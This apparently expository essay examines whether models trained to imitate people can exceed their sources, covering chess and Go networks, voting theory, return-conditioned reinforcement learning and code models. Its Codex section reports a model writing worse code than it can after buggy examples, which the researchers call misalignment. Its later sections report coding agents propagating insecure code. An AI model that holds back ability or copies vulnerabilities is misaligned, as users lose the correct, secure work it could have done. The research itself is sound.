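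Training on stronger players has limits too. Badanin continued training his network on games by players rated 2200 and above, which brought its rating to 1890 on a scale set by Stockfish (not comparable with Lichess ratings). He then made 14 copies and trained each on the games of one top player. Thirteen became better at predicting their player's moves, but all 14 stayed within about 40 points of 1890. These networks also played their most probable legal move, the method that lifts a network above weak players, but they remained far below the players they imitated, perhaps because strong players' best moves depend on calculation that the network can't reproduce.

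The theory of voting explains why a shared mistake is so damaging. By Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority of voters who are each right more than half the time becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided that their errors are independent. If the errors have an average correlation ρ, then N voters are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this to repeated attempts by a language model at competition mathematics. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes. However many voters there are, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case. *Odds Law* (2026) adds that if some situations mislead the whole group, the majority will be wrong in those situations no matter how many members vote.

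A benchmark of Colombian law shows how large the effect can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick it. These voters are language models, not human authors, but a network trained on people who share a misconception has the same problem, and adding more such people to the data won't remove it.

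### Specialists and combinations of knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform every source it learned from. One is voting, which the paper calls denoising. In selection, the model answers each question as the people who know about it would. In generalization, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

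Selection doesn't need a low temperature, because it doesn't assume that every source has equal weight everywhere. In the earlier example, the doctor and the lawyer each score 90% in their own subject and 30% in the other's. If the doctor writes 80% of the medical text and the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text, a network sampled at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% in both subjects. That is higher than the 60% each averages alone, but lower than the 90% they would score together if each answered only in their own subject.

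For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

where r_a(x) is the expected reward of a's answer to question x and g(a | x) is the probability that a text on x comes from a. In other words, the sources must tend to write more about the questions they are better at. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a source who is better at everything can satisfy it and still be impossible for the mixture to beat.

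People often write about what they know. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as exceptions, where the people who talk the most seem to be the least accurate. On such subjects, the selection of who writes would make a model worse than the average person.

To test all three mechanisms, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs in place of the others, generated paragraphs from what each expert believed, and trained language models on the paragraphs.

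In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. This was a favourable case for denoising, because the program chose each expert's false beliefs independently.

To test selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and assigned each expert some clusters to know about. A typical expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more often about familiar clusters. At the weakest preference tested, an expert was five times as likely to state a fact from a cluster it knew completely as one from a cluster it knew nothing about. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. Denoising may have contributed, since the program again picked the false beliefs at random.

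Generalization was much harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions such as which award a film's screenwriter had received, where one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award. The training data included 80,000 two-step facts of this form, but both steps of each fact fell within the same expert's area.

| How the model answered | Accuracy on questions that no expert could answer |
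|---|---|
| Shortcut: guess the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Direct answer | 34% |
| Direct answer, after training on more varied phrasing | 37% |
| Naming the intermediate person or thing first | Over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, but when it answered directly it usually failed to combine two of them. Abreu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that it should have learned to do so. If a network is biased toward the simplest solution that fits its data, it should store 54,500 single facts and a rule for joining them, which is simpler than storing 80,000 two-step facts separately. In practice the bias was too weak, or the rule too hard to learn, for this to happen reliably.

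Writing down the intermediate step helped most. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection, because each step is then a question that some expert can answer.

### Better than every source, but not superhuman

A network can outperform the best player in its training data by 450 rating points, even when the prompt doesn't mention skill. This result can be explained without assuming that the network searches for good moves internally. It complicates the idea of saturation, because quality may stop rising at the level of the best authors with their random errors removed. Someone who prompts a game network to play like a stronger player, and sees it play better, therefore needs to compare its play with and without that prompt at the same temperature. Otherwise they could mistake denoising for extrapolation.

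The evidence for text is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that they answered better at low temperatures. That shows some denoising, but the study did not compare the models with the individual people who wrote their training data.

These results fall far short of skill that no human has. ChessFormer 1000 became about as good as an average Lichess player. In any position that the data covers, a vote can only select a move that somebody already plays. A brilliant move that one player in a hundred finds will lose the vote to a decent one that half of them choose, so low temperature can remove rare brilliant moves as well as rare blunders. Zhang and colleagues write that denoising offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu and colleagues say that their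 framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would presumably acquire an ability that none of its sources had.

Cunningham argues that a model can beat the best human overall by removing noise and combining specialists' abilities, but that this can't beat a committee that always uses its best-qualified member. A model could beat that committee by noticing a pattern that people have missed. Suppose its training data includes centuries of astronomical observations with a cycle that no astronomer has recognized. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should predict an astronomer's answer, which leaves out the cycle. If given the opening of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict the observation itself, and using the cycle would make that prediction more accurate. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing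 this. If he is right about the mechanism, prompting for a great astronomer's opinion could produce a worse answer than prompting for an ordinary logbook entry.

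## Game models asked for more skill than they have seen

ChessFormer received no ratings, so users could not request a stronger player. Several other chess and Go networks take a rating or rank as an input, and another family of networks takes a target score. Both inputs are numbers, so a user can try to set them higher than any in the training data. Whether a network can process such a number depends on how it encodes the input, and most of these networks already have trouble near the top of the range they were trained on.

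### Chess networks with a rating setting

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained one network on 169 million Lichess games to predict human chess moves at every skill level. The network sorts ratings into bands, most of them 100 points wide, and learns a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each band. The last band covers every rating above 2000, so a request for a 3000-rated player gives the network the same input as a request for a 2100-rated one. Tang and colleagues chose bands because play doesn't change in proportion to rating. They list the single top band as a limitation, and add that the very best players are difficult to model because their moves are complex and deep.

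Even within the training range, a higher skill setting doesn't always favour better moves. The probability of the correct move rose at every step from the lowest band to the highest in only about 27% of test positions. This is a strict test, since a position fails it with one small dip, and the original Maia networks passed it in only 1% of positions. Still, most positions have no perfectly steady trend to continue past the top band.

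Tang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read chess concepts from the network's internal state, before and after the layers where the rating enters. After those layers, the state matched Stockfish's evaluation of the position more closely at high ratings than at low ones, but less closely than it had before them. Tang and colleagues think this drop may be an adjustment for human imperfection. If so, the network first evaluates positions more accurately than the players it predicts, and those layers then remove some of that accuracy. The classifiers don't show how much better the network would play without that loss.

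Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, used an encoding without a top band. Their network, Allie, has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. It learned one vector for a 500-rated player and one for a 3000-rated player, and it mixes them to represent any rating k:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

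A rating of 2500 is represented by 20% of the weak vector plus 80% of the strong one. The formula also works for a rating of 3500, which gives 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. A user could therefore request a rating above the range, but Allie fell short of the requested rating well before that point. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had Allie play people on Lichess, using four ways of choosing moves, and estimated its strength from the results. They collected 7,483 games, including some that the original Maia networks played for comparison.

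| How Allie chose its moves | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1, rating set to the opponent's | 1134 | 2136 |
| Most probable move, rating set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Sampling plus a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Sampling plus more search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

With the rating setting alone, Allie was a fair match for most players but scored only 11% against those above 2400. Always playing the most probable move had made ChessFormer stronger than the weak players it was trained on, but it still left Allie about 240 points short. The training data includes players at this level, so the network failed to reproduce even skill it had seen.

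Adding a search that explored about 50 continuations per move, on average, closed the gap. The search used the network's predictions to choose which moves to try and the network's estimate of who was winning to judge the results. Allie had learned both from human games, so no stronger chess program contributed. The network mainly lacked calculation. This is evidence against such a network learning an internal search that deepens with the requested rating, at least one deep enough for grandmaster play. If it had learned one, the added search should have helped much less.

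A newer network, Maia-3, also has a ceiling. *Matilda* (2026), which adds search to predictions of human moves, reports that Maia-3's rating setting stops being informative at about 2600 and that a setting of 3000 or more is outside its domain. Above the ceiling, Matilda has to tell players apart using a vector learned for each one. Among players rated over 2500, that vector accounts for only 16% of the variation in rating.

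### Go networks with a rank setting

In July 2024 KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, added a network trained to predict human moves. Users can set an amateur rank from 20 kyu, a beginner's rank, through 1 kyu and 1 dan to 9 dan, the highest rank available. They can also ask for professional play from a given year between 1800 and 2023.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested how strongly KataGo HumanSL plays at three amateur rank settings. At each setting, the network played 200 games by sampling from its predictions and another 200 by always taking the most probable move. Its opponent was a program of about the rank it was set to, so a network that matched its setting would win about half of its games.

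| Rank setting | Wins when sampling the predicted moves | Wins when playing the most probable move |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | 28% | 82.5% |
| 3 kyu | 38.5% | 97.5% |
| 2 dan | 24.5% | 96% |

Hsueh and Ikeda explain the right-hand column as a majority vote and the middle one as the result of occasional terrible moves, from which a player often can't recover. They got close to the requested rank with temperatures between about 0.83 and 0.95, after correcting the network's tendency to play too far from the opponent's last move. If someone set this network to 2 dan and always took its most probable move, it would play far above 2 dan, but the extra strength would come from the temperature.

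Their strength tests stop at 2 dan. For higher ranks, KataGo's release notes compare the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (in Go, reading means calculating ahead). According to the notes, the network predicts high dan players less accurately because those players do read. Two later results support this. When Hsueh and Ikeda mixed in predictions from KataGo's main network, which learned by playing against itself, accuracy on professional games from 2022 rose from 56.6% to 58.6%. In *Matilda*, adding a search to the human network improved predictions of professional moves by about 2% and of amateur moves by almost nothing. Stronger players therefore make more moves that a network trained to imitate people can't predict by itself.

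KataGo offers a 9-dan configuration whose play is described in the notes for version 1.15.3 as "possibly mildly-superhuman". It combines the human network with a search that uses the main network, which is far better than any person. The human network only biases the play towards a human style.

In the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer reports that moving the network's year setting from 2017 to 2018 sharply changes how often it predicts that professionals will make a particular corner invasion. Professionals were adopting the openings of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, at that time. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) explains that the amateur ranks come in two versions for the same reason, one for play before the change in style and one for play after. The network could learn this change because its training data included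 games from before and after it. A network trained only on games up to 2016 and set to 2018 would have had to infer the new style without examples.

### Raising skill inside the network

An experimenter can also adjust the network directly instead of asking it for more skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did this with the Chess-GPT networks, which learned from 16 million Lichess game records that did not include ratings. He first checked whether the networks estimate the players' skill. A linear classifier reading the larger network's internal state could tell players rated below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

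Karvonen then averaged the network's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a skill vector. Adding a small multiple of this vector to the internal state should make the network predict stronger players, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker ones. He had each version play Stockfish's lowest level, which he rates at about 1300, in 5,000 games from the normal starting position and 5,000 that began after 20 random moves.

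| Network and starting position | Win rate unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The largest gain, by a factor of 2.6, comes after random moves. Karvonen's explanation is that these look like the moves of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. The classifier labelled 99.4% of these games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. The network could play better than it did, and the vector recovered part of that ability.

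None of these results exceeds the skill in the training data. A win rate of 72.3% against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of about 1470. Karvonen notes that the training games average 1690, above the network's own level, which may be why the vector helps so little from a normal start. Rating scales differ, but the data also contains players rated above 2050, and the network is far below them. The vector separates strong players from weak ones in the data, but adding more of it doesn't lead to still stronger play. When Karvonen added too much, the network produced illegal moves and random characters.

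A fairer test of extrapolation would add the vector to a network that already plays as well as the best players in its data. Chess-GPT never played that well, so the experiment is better evidence about recovering hidden skill than about exceeding the data.

### Asking for a score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn reward. Its total reward over an episode, such as one game, is the return. In the offline version, the program learns only from recorded episodes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned this into a prediction problem, so that a user could ask for a high return much as one asks Allie for a high rating. The method works as follows:

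1. For every step of every recorded episode, add up the reward still to come. If an episode earned 0, 3 and 2 points, these totals are 5, 5 and 2.
2. Write the episode as a sequence: the reward still to come, what the player saw, the action taken, then the same three items for the next step.
3. Train a network to predict each action from everything before it.
4. To play, enter the return you want, let the network choose an action, subtract the reward it earns from the target, and repeat.

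A user who wants the best possible play may set the target in the last step higher than any return in the data. Chen and colleagues found that the returns the network achieved generally rose with the returns they requested. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could request a higher return than the best recorded episode had earned, which they took as a sign that the method can sometimes extrapolate. This is one of the few positive results for requests above the range of the data.

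Performance doesn't always saturate when the target return exceeds the best in the training data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) found that performance followed the target up to roughly the best return in the data, but a slightly higher target could make it drop sharply. The paper attributes this to both the network's architecture and the data, which contains few excellent episodes. Its remedy aims to make performance saturate instead of collapsing, by giving the best episodes more weight in training and adding a penalty that keeps the network's actions close to the recorded ones when the target is too high.

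Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, avoided impossible targets in another way. Their network first predicts the return R from the current position. The program then multiplies each possible return's probability by

$$\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

where R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest returns and κ sets how strongly to favour high ones. After rescaling the results to sum to one, it samples a return and asks the network for an action that fits it. Suppose the network gives returns of 20, 60 and 100 probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. With κ = 5 and returns between 0 and 100, these become about 6%, 33% and 61%. The program now usually asks for expert play, but a return that the network considers impossible keeps a probability of zero. The method gets the best out of mixed data without ever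 asking for more than the network thinks plausible.

### When a high target can work

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out conditions under which the method delivers the return requested. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of recorded episodes, from a given start, that earned the target return. Let ε be the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result. If the network has learned the data perfectly and the program lowers the target by each reward received, then

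$$\text{target} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

In a 10-step game with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points if one recorded episode in ten earned the target. If only one in a thousand did, the limit is about 100 points in a game that pays at most 10, so the guarantee is useless. For a target above everything in the data, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, even if the game involves no chance. The data contains no examples of what such a player does next, so the network's output depends on its inductive bias, as it does when a chess header gives a rating of 3000.

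A higher score may still be possible when the theorem's guarantee fails. For example, a game might have two starting points, A and B, that both lead to a junction. One recorded player starts at A and earns 4 points before the junction and 1 after it. Another starts at B and earns 1 point before the junction and 4 after it. Both score 5, but a player who starts at A and takes the second player's path after the junction would score 8.

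Suppose you start at A and ask for 8 points, which no recorded episode earned. If the network takes the usual route to the junction and earns 4 points, the remaining target is 4. The second player earned 4 from there, so the network can copy that player and finish with 8. It has then beaten every score in the data using only moves that players had already made. A network can therefore meet an out-of-range target by recombining recorded play, so a good result like the one on Seaquest doesn't by itself show that the network has acquired new skill.

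Researchers call this recombination stitching. Older reinforcement learning methods do it by estimating the value of each position, here 4 for the junction, and adding that to the points earned on the way. A Decision Transformer has no such step and may do something useless when given a target of 8. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still describes difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of these models, and covers variants designed to overcome it. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) proposes setting the target at each position to the best return that the data shows is achievable from there. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) also concerns how to set the target. Both papers focus on choosing a target the data can support, rather than on making the network reach an impossible one.

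### Luck mistaken for skill

A high target can also fail when the data contains plenty of episodes that reached it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action a in situation s, given a return of R:

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto P(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s, a)$$

The last factor is the chance that the action leads to exactly this return, not the action's average return. If a bad bet occasionally pays a fortune, a model asked for a fortune will select that bet.

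*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a game that offers one safe action and two gambles. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, the recorded players chose each action a third of the time.

| Action | What it pays | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 1 every time | 1 |
| Small bet | 1 half the time, otherwise −5 | −2 |
| Big bet | 5 one time in ten, otherwise −3 | −2.2 |

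A network that has learned the data perfectly and receives a target of 5 makes the big bet every time, because only the big bet ever pays 5, and it averages −2.2. A network that imitated the players, with no target, would average about −1.1. A target of 1 works better but not well. Everyone who took the coin earned 1, and so did half of those who made the small bet, so the network takes the coin two-thirds of the time and makes the small bet otherwise, for an average of 0. More data wouldn't help, because the network already predicts correctly how the players who earned 5 or 1 had played.

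The problem usually gets worse as the target rises. Suppose half of the players are steady and half are reckless. The steady players' scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reckless players' scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 5. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a request leads to the following results.

| Score requested | Chance of copying a steady player | Average score achieved |
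|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 9.5 |
| 12 | 64% | 8.2 |
| 14 | 1% | 5.0 |

A reckless player occasionally scores 14, while a steady one almost never does. The network therefore correctly predicts that a score of 14 came from a reckless player, so a user who asks for a higher score gets worse play.

This can also happen in games without dice. Paster and colleagues built a version of Connect Four in which the opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block four pieces in the rightmost column. A player can win by playing perfectly to the end, or win quickly by stacking pieces in that column if the opponent fails to block them. The records count both as wins, so a network asked for a win may copy the second strategy, which usually loses. The same could happen with a chess network asked only for games that White won, since some of those wins came from traps that a better opponent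 would have avoided.

They solve this by grouping similar episodes and labeling each one with its group's average return. In the gambling game, every episode with the big bet would then be labeled −2.2, and a request for a high return would select the coin. A chess rating similarly summarizes many games, so a single lucky win hardly changes it. Averaging removes most of the luck from the label, but the network still has no examples labeled higher than the highest average in the data. In the gambling game that average is 1, so a request for 5 would again match no examples.

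## Code and web text with signs of quality

Game records can include ratings and scores, but most text has no explicit measure of its author's skill. A language model has to infer an author's competence from indirect signs, such as whether the code so far works or which website a page came from. Experimenters can change these signs and measure how much the quality of the model's output changes with them.

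### Codex and subtle bugs

OpenAI made the Codex family of models by training GPT models further on code from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, predicts that such a model will continue confused code with more confused code, even when it could write something better.

To test this, the researchers gave Codex programming problems preceded by examples of code. Some prompts had correct examples, and others had examples with subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors or single-character typos. The buggy code compiled and often ran without an error message, but gave wrong answers. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. The gap, which the researchers report only in plots, grew with the size of the model. Instructing Codex to write correct code helped a little but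 didn't close the gap. Codex also fell short of its best when the prompt contained no examples.

A larger model has more skill to hide, and it may also be better at noticing the signs of a careless author. Suppose careful and careless programmers are equally common. A small model solves 20% of problems when predicting a careful one and 12% when predicting a careless one, and the examples only move its weight on the careful author to 60% or 40%. It then solves 16.8% of problems after clean code and 15.2% after buggy code. A large model might solve 70% and 35%, with weights of 90% and 10%. It would solve 66.5% after clean code and 38.5% after buggy code. The gap has grown from 1.6 points to 28, although the large model writes better code than the small one in both cases. (These numbers are invented.)

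The researchers classed the result as misalignment. They call a model misaligned if it can do what the user wants and can distinguish when the user wants it, but does something else. They count an ability as present if a better prompt or a little further training brings it out. Codex wrote good code after clean examples, which showed that it had the ability.

The researchers think that the model being confused by unusual, buggy prompts contributed little to the result, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose kinds of bugs they expected to be common there.

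### A bug in the code to be continued

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found a much larger drop, but it has a different explanation. They took correct solutions to interview-style programming problems and swapped one operator for its opposite, such as plus for minus, keeping the change only if the whole program then failed a test. Then they cut the program off somewhere after the change and asked a model to finish it. This gave them 1,896 test cases. For more realistic bugs, they used rejected entries to coding contests, paired with accepted entries by the same person.

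The table shows how often the finished program passed every test, for two of the models. In the middle row, the contest prompts also kept the lines that read the input.

| Code in the prompt | CodeGen 2B, swapped operator | InCoder 6B, swapped operator | CodeGen 2B, contest bug | InCoder 6B, contest bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beginning | 54.9% | 50.6% | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| Problem description only | 9.3% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
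| Beginning with a bug | 3.1% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

A model can fail this test even if it writes the original, correct ending, because the researchers kept only bugs that break the program with that ending. Dinh and colleagues inspected CodeGen's failures and found that in 90% of the test cases its usual completions were the same as for the correct beginning. This suggests that the model mostly failed to react to the bug, rather than writing worse code to match a bad programmer's. In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in separate examples, so Codex could write a correct solution without repairing anything.

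A language model's probabilities contain some information about these bugs. Dinh and colleagues looked for the line where the written token was much less probable than the model's top prediction, had a second model rewrite that line, and then had CodeGen complete the code. This raised CodeGen 2B's score from 3.1% to 24.9% on code with swapped operators, but lowered it from 54.9% to 49.6% on code without bugs. On contest bugs, the method reached only 7.2%, less than CodeGen scored from the problem description alone.

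Models can also write a bug that isn't in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs that programmers had fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, the code up to the faulty line and compared the next line each model wrote with the buggy and fixed versions. On average, a model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the buggy lines matched the old bug exactly, compared with 83% for GPT-4o.

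The context stopped before the faulty line, so the models didn't copy the bug from the prompt. They may have memorized it from public code, or it may be a natural mistake at that point. The comparison also relies on similarity of wording, so it can misjudge a correct line that differs from the programmer's fix. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the models inferred that the author was unskilled.

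### Newer models and coding agents

More recent studies look at code that a model edits or adds to. *Coding in a Bubble* (2026) tests models on bugs that arise when someone moves code into a new program, such as a variable that the new program doesn't define. In a manual analysis of 1,250 failures, the models had missed the bug and reproduced it unchanged in nearly 60% of cases. Such code may have worked where it came from, so a model could copy the bug without judging the code's author to be careless.

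*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) comes closer to the Codex design. It studies coding agents, models that read and edit a project's files by themselves. The agents wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. They wrote more secure code with secure neighbouring code than with none, even when the new code didn't depend on its neighbours and the prompt contained no instruction to consult them.

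The survey *SoK* (2025) reports a contrary result. Its experiment used 200 functions with known security flaws of 75 types. Some prompts contained the flawed version and others the patched one. Models given the patched version reproduced vulnerabilities as often as those given the flawed one, which the survey attributes to habits learned in training. Another possible reason is that the two versions contained nearly the same evidence about the author, since a patch may change only a line or two.

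Coding agents have also had post-training, which complicates the comparison with Codex. Programmers usually want new code to match the code around it, so the agents' developers may have rewarded them for following existing conventions. An agent could then adopt an insecure convention because it was trained to match existing code, rather than because it predicted that a careless programmer would write the next file.

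### Training with quality labels

If a model has to guess quality from context, one remedy is to tell it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* suggests labelling the training data by code quality and then putting the "high quality" label in front of every prompt. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with small models of 124 million parameters, under the name conditional training:

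1. Split each training document into sentences, or into lines for code.
2. Score each piece with an automatic judge.
3. Put a "good" marker before pieces that score above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.
4. Train the model to predict the text together with its markers.
5. To generate text, start with the "good" marker.

The judges measured whether text was toxic, whether it contained personal information such as email addresses, and whether Python code followed the language's style guide. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for one given the "good" marker, about 13 times lower. Both figures come from sampling at the same temperature, so denoising by a lower temperature doesn't explain the difference.

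Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering out the bad documents. Filtering produced the best style scores, but it reduced general ability more than markers did on two of the three tasks. With markers, a model can learn facts and grammar from bad text while learning when not to imitate it.

The marker brings out only the quality that the judge measured, so a marker for good style doesn't also bring out correctness. On a test of working code, models trained with style markers solved fewer problems than an ordinary model did.

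The rest of the prompt also affects the output, and can weaken the marker's effect. Korbak and colleagues used another model to search, over ten rounds, for prompts that provoked bad output. On toxicity and personal information, the model with markers stayed up to ten times better than the ordinary one, but its output kept getting worse as the search went on and showed no sign of levelling off. This fits the arithmetic of the novice and the expert, in which a label and the surrounding text both count as evidence and enough of one can outweigh the other.

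### Real and invented web addresses

A web address takes less work to use as a label, because web documents already have one. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text without website names. A model trained without the names needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

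At test time, a user can put a web address before a question to suggest where the text comes from. Gao and colleagues compared the addresses of two real sites, the trivia site Fact Monster and the message board 4chan, which is known for offensive posts. The last row of the table gives the same model's scores with no address but five solved examples in the prompt.

| What comes before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
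|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan's address | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster's address | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |
| Five solved examples | 75.7% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 51.2% |

Each test used 1,000 questions, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. The gain of 6.2 points on CommonsenseQA is larger than that, but giving the model five examples raised its score by 9.1. The trivia site's address seems to help partly in the same way as the examples, by indicating that a quiz question with a correct answer follows. It mainly brings out knowledge the model already had.

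Prompting a model with an invented web address comes closer to testing whether it can predict an author it has never read. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each test, such as "factquizmaster" for OpenBookQA and "socialskillsassessment" for a test of social reasoning. They chose the addresses without trial and error, to avoid tuning them to the test. With five examples also in the prompt, the invented addresses raised the model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%. The ordinary model, trained without addresses in front of its documents, went from 55.7% to 55.8%.

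The half-point effect is small and uneven. The score rose by 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA and fell by 1.5 on ARC-Easy. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues credit "factquizmaster" with a gain of 6 points, but their detailed results show that gain for the real Fact Monster. The invented names may have helped less because the five examples had already shown the model what kind of answer to give. A fair comparison would test real and invented addresses under the same conditions.

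Gao and colleagues also replaced every address in training with a random string, one per site, and the model's average stayed at 56.7%. The benefit during training therefore comes from knowing which documents share a source, whatever the source is called. But a new random string would give that model no information. An invented address can help only through words such as "fact" and "quiz", which also appear in the names of sites the model has read.

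The imaginary site is therefore new in name but familiar in kind. This is the easier version of Sutskever's claim, in which the model meets a new combination of known characteristics. None of the invented names describes a source more knowledgeable than every site in the data. (Other researchers have used dates as metadata, which in principle would let a user ask for text from the future.)

### Inferring an author or copying a pattern

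A model's output could match the quality of the surrounding text in two ways. The model may infer what kind of author or source it is reading and predict what that author would write. Or it may repeat local patterns, such as leaving an input unchecked because the previous function did. The model can repeat patterns without estimating the author's competence, and doing so also lowers the training loss because programmers often repeat themselves.

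Labels and web addresses are better evidence that a model infers the quality of a source, because they contain no code or answers to copy. When adding 4chan's address lowers a model's quiz score, the model must be using something it learned about 4chan. It may partly be using topic and format, though, since a trivia site's address implies short factual answers as well as correct ones. The copied bugs in *Coding in a Bubble* are better explained by the model repeating code it was shown.

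The Codex and coding-agent results could come from either copying the examples or inferring how careful their author was. Even an unrelated neighbouring file can show a safe way to build a database query, which an agent could reuse without inferring anything about the programmer. An experimenter could separate the two mechanisms by putting only one kind of bug in the examples and counting other kinds in the output. If a model shown only off-by-one errors also fails to handle empty lists more often, it has probably inferred a careless author, whereas if only the off-by-one errors increase, it is probably copying.

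Chess is a clearer case because the random moves that weakened Chess-GPT contained no useful pattern for it to repeat. A skill vector like Karvonen's, computed from the difference between a model's internal states on good and bad code, could show whether buggy examples lower an estimate of the author's competence inside the model.

### Recovering ability and exceeding the data

A cue recovers ability if it brings out skill that the model has but doesn't show under a careless prompt. It exceeds the data if it makes the output better than the best text the model learned from. The Codex experiment measures recovery, because its evidence of higher ability is how the same model performs with a cleaner prompt. With a web address in the prompt, Gao and colleagues' models scored at most 66.1% on CommonsenseQA, while a good quiz site's answer key is presumably almost always right.

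For conditional training, the limit follows from the method. Write R(x) for the judge's score of a piece of text x, and t for the threshold. A model that has learned its data perfectly gives

$$P(x \mid \text{good}) = \begin{cases} P(x)/P(\text{good}) & \text{if } R(x) \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and the threshold for "good" is 8, the marker raises the average from 5.5 to 9. The marker selects from the top of the existing range, and a user has no way to request a score of 12.

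Whole documents are a partial exception, because Korbak and colleagues label each line or sentence separately. If each line of code independently has a 95% chance of being good, only about 0.6% of 100-line programs are good throughout (0.95¹⁰⁰). A user who put the "good" marker before every line could get such a program every time. If the training data happened to contain none, the result would be cleaner than any program in it. Each line would still be of a quality that the model had seen, as with stitching in games.

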